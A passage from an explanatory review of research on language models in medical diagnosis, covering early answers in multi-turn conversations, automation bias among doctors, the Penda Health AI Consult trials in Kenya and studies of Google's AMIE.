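Long conversations are one suspected cause of stopping too early. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models tasks such as programming and arithmetic, either in one message or spread over several. Average performance fell from 90% with one message to 65% with several, and the drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. The models proposed complete solutions early, filled in missing details with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong attempts. When the researchers repeated all the information in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 77%, still short of the 93% it achieved with a single message. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to models misunderstanding what the user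 wants rather than to a lack of ability.

Conversation length alone doesn't explain the medical results well. When Fang and colleagues put the question last, the conversation was just as long, but models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Length may still contribute in OncoRounds, where the record of a case could exceed 10,000 tokens by the last round. But the last round was also when a model had the strongest grounds for treating the diagnosis as settled, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

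The OncoRounds researchers also say that models stop too early because they are trained on complete cases. Textbooks, case reports and exam questions usually present findings already gathered and then give the diagnosis. They contain many descriptions followed by an answer and few followed by "I need a blood count first". The near-perfect scores on complete cases fit this explanation.

Evidence from models with extra medical training is mixed. In Fang and colleagues' test, Med42-70B answered 99.9% of cases after seeing only the question and its options, with no information about the patient. MedGemma-27B, another medical model, waited longer than any other model in the nine-turn cases. Medical texts can't be the whole cause, because Laban and colleagues also saw early answers in programming and arithmetic. None of these studies changed a model's training to see whether the early answers went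 away.

A third possible cause is the scoring rule described earlier, which rewards guessing over answering "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame this rule for false statements in general. An early diagnosis is also a guess that is sometimes right, so the rule may encourage it too. An earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little.

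Kim and Jung gave models 4 points for a correct choice and 0 for abstaining, and set the penalty for a wrong choice at 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Choosing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 11%, 20% or 33% respectively, so a model that accounted for the penalty should have abstained more as it grew. At every penalty, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option in about 13% of the questions it could solve, and the other models changed little.

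One would expect this if models had learned a habit of answering in training and a line in the prompt barely changed it. It would also happen if they were sure that one of the remaining options was right, which is the false confidence that Hu and colleagues want to test for separately.

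## Do doctors catch the model's errors?

A diagnosis that a language model reached too early or failed to revise does no harm when the doctor reading it recognises the mistake. How much a doctor's review helps depends on how often the doctor rejects wrong diagnoses, how often the doctor rejects right ones, and which diagnoses the doctor chooses instead.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's first diagnosis is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a doctor rejects 60% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The doctor catches 6 errors, misses 4, and discards 4.5 correct answers. If the doctor always finds the right diagnosis after rejecting a wrong one, 91.5 patients get the right diagnosis, compared with 90 from the model alone. If the doctor finds it only half the time, the total is 88.5, slightly worse than with no review.

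The 60% catch rate may also be too high. If the model errs mainly on cases where doctors struggle too, the doctor might catch only 20% of its errors. Then 8 errors get through, and at most 87.5 patients get the right diagnosis.

### Doctors with and without GPT-4

Doctors can also lose the benefit of a good model by not using its correct answers. In a late 2023 trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors, about half of them residents, an hour to work through up to six difficult vignettes (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4.

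For each case, the doctors wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

GPT-4's 92% is the share of available points it earned, not the share of cases it diagnosed correctly. The score comes from only three runs on six cases, with a prompt the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts and had no training in doing so. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but the plausible range is 2 to 30.

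Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompting might have helped the doctors. The trial did not test this or any other explanation, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of such studies. The doctors may have rejected good advice, or never asked a question that would have produced it.

### Errors that researchers plant

Real errors are too uncommon to study easily, so some researchers insert errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models and checking their output. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had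 put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

Doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on a scale like Goh's, and doctors with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages cover all six vignettes, only three of which contained errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, first-choice accuracy in them was about 29 points lower.

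This is good evidence of *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. As Sánchez notes, the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. It also had no group that worked without advice. A related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, made that comparison with 60 doctors who had similar training. They scored 71.4% with a model and 42.6% without one, according to Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Even advice that was wrong half the time may therefore have been better than none, although the two trials may have differed in their doctors and cases.

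Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 trained doctors six vignettes with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three. A randomly chosen group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three models from different families. The researchers report that this group scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% range 1.4 to 13.9).

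The traffic light both reminded doctors to be careful and showed them the combined assessment of three other models, and the trial can't separate the two effects. Planted errors are also unusually easy for this method to catch, because they come from the researchers and the other models are unlikely to share them. Models that have learned from similar text may well make the same real mistake, and the light would then wrongly show green.

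The biggest problem with planted errors is their frequency, since doctors in these trials received wrong advice in half of their cases. If a real model is wrong in 10% of cases and each error causes the same 29-point loss, the average loss is about 3 points, and the doctors also benefit from good advice in the other 90%. But doctors may respond differently when errors are rare. A doctor has less reason to check the next answer after seeing fifty correct ones in a row, but may check everything after catching a glaring mistake. The trials could therefore overstate or understate the risk of any single error.

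Sánchez describes an experiment in which radiologists assessed mammograms with the help of software that supposedly rated how suspicious each image was. The researchers had in fact written the software's suggestions. To build trust, they made the first ten correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Sánchez notes that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use.

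Software can also mislead doctors by leaving things out. In another study in the same review, ten British readers checked breast scans with cancers that the software had missed. They found a median of 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it. For a diagnosis in words, the equivalent would be a list that omits the patient's pulmonary embolism. None of the trials with planted errors reports how often doctors noticed such omissions.

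### The model's own errors

To study a model's real mistakes, researchers have to show doctors its unaltered answers, including the wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this with 46 doctors who treat skin disease, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, saw the answer from a system called CORA, and could then change their own. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, then uses a language model, Llama-4 Scout, to write an answer with citations.

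The doctors were right 70.8% of the time on their own and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answer. The published totals also allow a count of what happened to CORA's right and wrong answers:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right at first | 473 decisions, 467 still right afterwards | 48 decisions, 31 still right afterwards |
| Doctor wrong at first | 171 decisions, 110 right afterwards | 44 decisions, none right afterwards |

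CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of these (34%). It was right in the other 644, and the doctors finished with a wrong answer in 67 of them (10%). At those rates, about 84 of the 100 patients in the opening example would get the right diagnosis, compared with 90 from the model alone. In the study, CORA was right 87.5% of the time, about five points more than the doctors who had seen its answers.

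The doctors gained a great deal from CORA, but their review did not make its answers more accurate. Some of the gain may come from a second look at the question, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The questions came from exams, and the researchers used only those for which CORA had rated its sources sufficient.

In nearly half of the decisions where CORA was wrong, the doctor had been wrong from the start. Such shared errors also make automation bias hard to measure. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) dealt with this by running their diagnostic assistant in the background even when doctors couldn't see it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. The assistant displayed suggestions during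 a randomly chosen set of these consultations.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of the consultations in which they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those in which they couldn't. Most of these matching errors would therefore have happened anyway, and the remaining 17-point difference could be chance. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. The cases were deliberately hard, the doctors could not look anything up, and the study lists the assistant's maker, Medsys AI, among its authors' affiliations.

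Agreement between doctor and software is not evidence that either is right. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that doctors chose a diagnosis from the software's list in 84.2% of 102,059 real online visits, but they had seen the list before choosing.

### Too much trust and too little

Doctors can err by accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice, and reducing one error can increase the other. If a warning made the doctor in the opening example more suspicious of every answer, the doctor might reject 80% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. The doctor would then accept 2 wrong answers instead of 4, but reject 13.5 right answers instead of 4.5.

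Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error causes. If accepting a wrong answer causes 10 units of harm and discarding a right one causes 1, perhaps because the doctor orders another test and reaches the diagnosis later, the warning reduces total harm from 44.5 units to 33.5. If each causes 1 unit, the warning increases total harm from 8.5 units to 15.5. The warning therefore makes more sense for an embolism than for a muscle strain.

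Encouraging trust, on the other hand, can lead doctors to accept wrong answers, as Chanda's study shows. The doctors marked whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched to its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it and 34.0% if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer 34.8% of the time if they saw support and 92.0% if they saw none.

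A cited passage can be about the right disease or drug and still not show that the answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues conclude that doctors can rely on citations instead of checking the answer, though citations are meant to encourage checking. The evidence for harm is thin because it comes from only 48 decisions, and the doctor gave up a right answer in 17 of them. The researchers also didn't vary the citations. Doctors rated them after seeing CORA's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have found the citations more convincing.

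An aid can reduce both failures only if it helps doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. A warning that applies equally to every answer can't do this.

### The form of the explanation

A model's explanation might be such an aid, if doctors can check it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested three forms of advice from GPT-4 on 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases with CT or MRI scans. One group had no help, and the other three saw either a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

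Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised doctors' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no help. Seeing a single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and seeing a ranked list by 2.5, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

The ranked list did worst when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists gave its wrong first choice as their own diagnosis in 63% to 80% of such cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for a single diagnosis and 30% for step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because a differential diagnosis is supposed to protect against premature closure. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diseases that aren't on it.

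Part of the difference came from GPT-4's own accuracy, which was 80% when it reasoned step by step and 65% for the first entry on its lists. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this in a statistical model, but disappeared when they kept only the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and these cases differed somewhat between formats. Some of the lists' errors may have been on cases where radiologists would have made the same mistake without GPT-4's help.

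Step-by-step reasoning can help even when it isn't what produced the answer, because a radiologist can check it against the scan.

### Which opinion comes first?

A doctor who sees the model's diagnosis first may anchor on it. One remedy is to have doctors write down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 doctors, using the vignettes and scoring from Goh's trial. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse the case itself, then set out where it and the doctor agreed or disagreed, and criticise both its own analysis and the doctor's.

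Doctors averaged 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be chance. The doctors who went first had averaged 75% before seeing the model's output. The model alone averaged 87%. These doctors clearly benefited from the model, unlike Goh's, and the instructions may explain why. The trials were also a year apart, and far fewer of these doctors were new to such tools.

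When doctors assessed a case before seeing the model's analysis, their final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases after they saw it and got worse in 12. Doctors who saw the analysis first did better still on these two parts, by 8.9 points, which isn't surprising with a model that is usually right. The trial had no planted errors, so it could not show how well assessing the case first protects doctors from bad advice.

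The order also affected the model. When doctors went first, they pasted their own answers in with the case, and the model was supposed to ignore them while it made its list. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. This agreement can look like a second opinion when the model may only have copied the doctor's answers. Software could prevent this by generating the model's list from the case alone and hiding it until the doctor has answered.

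Bentegeac's trial used a fixed set of suggestions in this way. In it, 97 kidney specialists and other doctors, most of them in France, worked on up to ten difficult kidney cases. One group wrote down its diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestions and could then revise its answers. The share of this group's answers that included the right diagnosis among the first three rose from 25.4% to 57.5%. The share was 37.2% in the group without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The AI group's initial 25.4% is oddly low compared with the other group's 37.2%. Its doctors may have tried less hard at first because they knew that help was coming, which would exaggerate the improvement.

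Doctors corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 answers that they got wrong at first but GPT-5 got right. They seem to have held on to their first diagnosis, as GPT-5 with reasoning did when a simulated doctor argued against its wrong answers.

The trial also reports that only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 are probably all the answers that were right at first, including those where GPT-5 was right too. That would explain why going from 69 right answers to 153 (69 − 1 + 85) matches the reported rise from 25.4% to 57.5%. The trial therefore doesn't show how often doctors resisted a wrong suggestion.

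In a small mammogram study, six radiologists read 200 examinations with software whose rating the researchers had shifted by one category in 30% of cases. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before making their own reading, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they had already made a correct reading, they changed it to match the software almost as often, in 33.9% of cases. Both rates fell to about 17% when heatmaps marked the areas that had influenced the software. Every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the last of three rounds, though, so practice may have contributed.

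Making a diagnosis before seeing the model's suggestions also protects doctors from its errors only if they know the disease. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 Chinese doctors each diagnosed five rare blood diseases. They first worked alone, then saw ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally saw its reasoning. The advice helped less experienced doctors but not specialists in blood disease. When the right disease was missing from the list, doctors often failed to improve, and some got worse.

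### Signing off afterwards

Doctors in all these trials worked on the cases themselves. In remote sign-off, a system interviews the patient and a doctor checks its work later. Laws generally require a licensed professional to be responsible for a diagnosis, and this arrangement meets that requirement without the doctor attending the interview.

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built such a system from AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic model. One component interviews the patient by text, forms a differential diagnosis and asks questions to narrow it down. A second checks every reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice. A third writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. The supervising doctor reads the transcript and the note, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a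 follow-up consultation.

In the test, actors played patients in 60 scenarios. AMIE, early-career family doctors, and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants each interviewed a patient in every scenario under the same rules. Experienced doctors then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them. After review, the first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of AMIE's cases, 53.3% of the early-career doctors' cases, and 63.3% of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases.

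Independent doctors judged that the reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of AMIE's 60 cases and made it worse in 13. The same reviewers improved 12 of the early-career doctors' 60 diagnoses, which left more room for improvement. When a system is usually right, its reviewers have more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix an error, as the arithmetic at the start of this section shows.

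The reviewers approved a message in 93.3% of AMIE's cases, leaving only four patients for follow-up. AMIE had asked about only 64.2% of the warning signs listed for each scenario. That was more than either human group asked about, but a reviewer reading a transcript can't tell how the patient would have answered the missing questions. The independent doctors approved of the reviewer's decision in only half of AMIE's cases. When they disapproved, it was usually because of the editing.

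Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing an AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce normal practice and probably underestimates the clinicians, who had to work under rules designed for AMIE. The reviewers were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient, but none would have faced the consequences of a missed diagnosis.

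## What happened with real patients?

The most thorough test of a language model in routine care took place at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. The model checked clinicians' notes during patient visits. Reviewing doctors found fewer errors in the records of clinicians who had this help, but a randomised trial did not show that their patients did better.

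Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who works alone after three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes Penda's earlier attempts to support these clinicians with software. Reminders built into the record system in 2019 and 2020, along with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to more than 90%, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. In February 2024 Penda added a language model that clinicians could consult by clicking a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. As with the earlier programs, a clinician who felt sure had no reason to consult it.

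### How AI Consult works

In January 2025 Penda introduced a version of the tool, AI Consult, that runs automatically. The record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines. Whenever the clinician fills in one of these fields and moves on, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, with a summary of clinical guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

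Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions also raised red alerts for so many gaps in the patient's history that clinicians might have started ignoring the alerts. Penda relaxed that rule, but missing vital signs still triggered a red alert.

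Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed that he was born with a heart defect. Without the alert, she would have sent him home because a cold explained the fever well enough, which is an example of search satisficing. Njeri says she finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

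### Fewer errors in the records

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits (39,849 according to its summary, but the two groups add up to 39,579). The software also ran silently for the other clinicians, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

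A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% range 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits. That works out to diagnostic errors in about 34.5% of visits without the tool and 29% with it.

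Those rates are high, and the reviewers often disagreed. When two doctors checked the same visit record for a diagnostic error, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.23 out of 1. Random disagreement would usually hide a difference between the groups, so it probably did not create this one.

The length of the notes is a bigger concern because reviewers saw only the record, and a fuller record can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, and those without it wrote about 490. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, also funded the study, selected the reviewers and took part in the analysis.

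The alert colours corresponded to the reviewers' judgments. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the last alert about the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was a green tick.

Penda's safety reports included two deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The silent version of the tool had raised several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician had the tool. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the alerts were not displaying reliably, and nobody could establish whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, the tool missed the problem. One of the missed problems was a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

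### What active promotion added

In February, clinicians had the tool and some training, but Penda did little to encourage them to act on the alerts. From March, colleagues who used the tool well coached the others, and managers praised clinics that responded to alerts. Each clinician with the tool also learned how often they left a red alert unresolved and how they ranked against their peers.

| Type of error | Reduction in February | Reduction from March |
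|---|---|---|
| History | 17% | 32% |
| Tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The February reductions for diagnosis and treatment could both be due to chance. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. This share later fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

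Promotion probably explains much of the improvement, but in February Penda also fixed slow responses and rewrote some of the model's instructions. Clinicians with the tool also received the coaching and feedback, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that support from the effect of the alerts. In the British study of abdominal pain, feedback on doctors' own results was also associated with better diagnosis.

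Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which at least one field was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and hardly changed among the others. Those with the tool may have been making fewer mistakes, or learning to write notes that the model wouldn't flag.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

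### The randomised trial

A separate trial then used patients' outcomes as its main measure. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned the patients on days 3 and 14.

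Treatment failure meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing whether the clinician had the tool.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% range 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool even though the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it. Michigan Public's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures is based on this adjusted odds ratio.

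Such a reversal can happen because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. If treatment fails more often at such a clinic regardless of the clinician, the raw percentages make the tool look worse than it is. But there were fewer than 200 failures in total, so the adjusted estimate depends a good deal on the statistical model.

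If 20 of every 1,000 patients have a treatment failure without the tool, the interval's odds ratios of 0.55 to 1.08 correspond to about 11 to 22 failures with it. The interval therefore excludes preventing more than about 9 failures per 1,000 patients, which narrowly rules out the halving that the trial was designed to detect. It doesn't rule out a reduction of a quarter or no effect. A second analysis by Agweyu and colleagues gave a wider range, from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to 1 more.

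Care again looked better in the notes. In 2,000 reviewed visits, clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. They could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, however, so some of the improvement may be in the wording of the notes. On measures that depend less on wording, the groups did not differ much. Clinicians with and without the tool were about equally likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnose high blood pressure and identify malnourished children.

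There were 27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths among patients in the trial, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### Why did fewer errors not mean fewer treatment failures?

Treatment failure was much rarer than diagnostic error. The 2025 study implies diagnostic errors in about 345 of every 1,000 visits without the tool, while treatment failed in about 20 of every 1,000 patients in the trial. Even if diagnostic errors caused every failure, only about 6% of the errors could have led to one. At that rate, preventing 55 errors would prevent about 3 failures per 1,000 patients, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10. The tool could do better if the errors it prevents are more dangerous than average, as red alerts are meant to ensure. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told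 Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Many of the errors probably had no effect on how the patient felt two weeks later. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses pass without treatment. A clinician who mistakes a viral infection for a bacterial one may prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic, but the patient still recovers.

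Other errors cause harm later. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, rarely causes trouble within 14 days. If Njeri had sent the infant home, his cold would probably have cleared up in the usual time, and a trial like this one could have counted the visit as a success.

The outcome measure may have penalised good care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they got the medicines they expected. A clinician who rightly refuses an antibiotic might therefore see more patients return with symptoms that haven't cleared up yet, and some of those visits would count as failures in the trial.

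Clinicians also often did not fully follow the advice. Reviewers considered 92% of 1,000 red alerts from the trial safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

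The clinicians in the comparison group may also have been unusually good. Penda already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback. The trial also began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the comparison group may have used AI Consult for weeks and kept the habits they learned from it.

The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, but the rarity of treatment failures alone would be enough to hide a benefit of the size the 2025 study suggests.

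### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which interviewed patients itself, whereas AI Consult only advised clinicians. Between April and November 2025, 100 adult patients of a Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center primary care clinic discussed their symptoms with AMIE by text, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, and the clinic sent the doctor the transcript and a summary.

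One of seven internists supervised each chat live. The patient shared their screen over a video call, and the supervisor watched with camera and microphone off. The supervisor had to stop the chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the conversation seriously distressed the patient, if what AMIE wrote could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, on the same call, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

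No supervisor stopped a chat. According to the preprint, supervisors made remarks to three patients. They asked one about symptoms to rule out an emergency, told another when to seek emergency care, and corrected AMIE's statement to the third that a past operation was still to come. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats.

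None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%. It would probably be higher among unselected patients, because clinic staff had already redirected anyone who needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. Patients also needed a laptop or desktop computer and knew that a doctor was watching. The study therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise an emergency in practice. This much supervision saves no labour, since one doctor watched the chat and another clinician then saw the patient.

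Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had ranked that diagnosis first in 55 of 98 patients (56%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and somewhere on its list of up to seven in 88 (90%). These figures may be too high, because the record was not independent of AMIE. For 52 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on the judgment of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first. Clinicians reported in 44 of the 60 surveys they returned that they had seen the transcript or summary before the visit.

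Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' lists of possible diagnoses about equally. They found the clinicians' plans for tests and treatment more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient and read the medical record.

The researchers also looked at how AMIE's list of diagnoses changed during each conversation. When the final list was right, it had usually been fairly accurate from the first exchange and improved with further questions. When the final list was wrong, more questions did not help. AMIE's confidence rose in both cases, so a supervisor could not have used that confidence to spot the failures. The researchers compare this to premature closure in doctors, but anchoring may describe it better because AMIE kept asking questions.

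The study had no comparison group of patients who saw a doctor without first talking to AMIE, and Google's parent company funded it. A nationwide randomised study with the American healthcare provider Included Health was still under way when Google Research published *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* in August 2026.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

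AMIE's patients then saw a clinician who could interpret the list. People who ask a chatbot at home, as ChatGPT Health users do, have to decide for themselves what to tell it and which of its suggestions to believe. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 1,298 UK adults did this.

Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios, which included a brain haemorrhage, gallstones and a common cold. They chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. A randomly chosen group used any source they liked, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. The others used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

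| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 26 percentage points fewer cases when talking with participants than when given the full scenario. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's answer, so more than half of the loss came after the model had named a relevant condition.

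Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to find out what went wrong. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and only 7 of those participants supplied more later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

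Two participants given the brain haemorrhage scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which points strongly to a haemorrhage. The different answers therefore weren't arbitrary, although Bean and colleagues present them as inconsistent responses to nearly identical messages. The first answer was still dangerous, because the other symptoms were alarming enough to need emergency care. The model advised rest without asking how the headache began, which is premature closure.

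The later loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.3, of which 39% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than if they had chosen at random.

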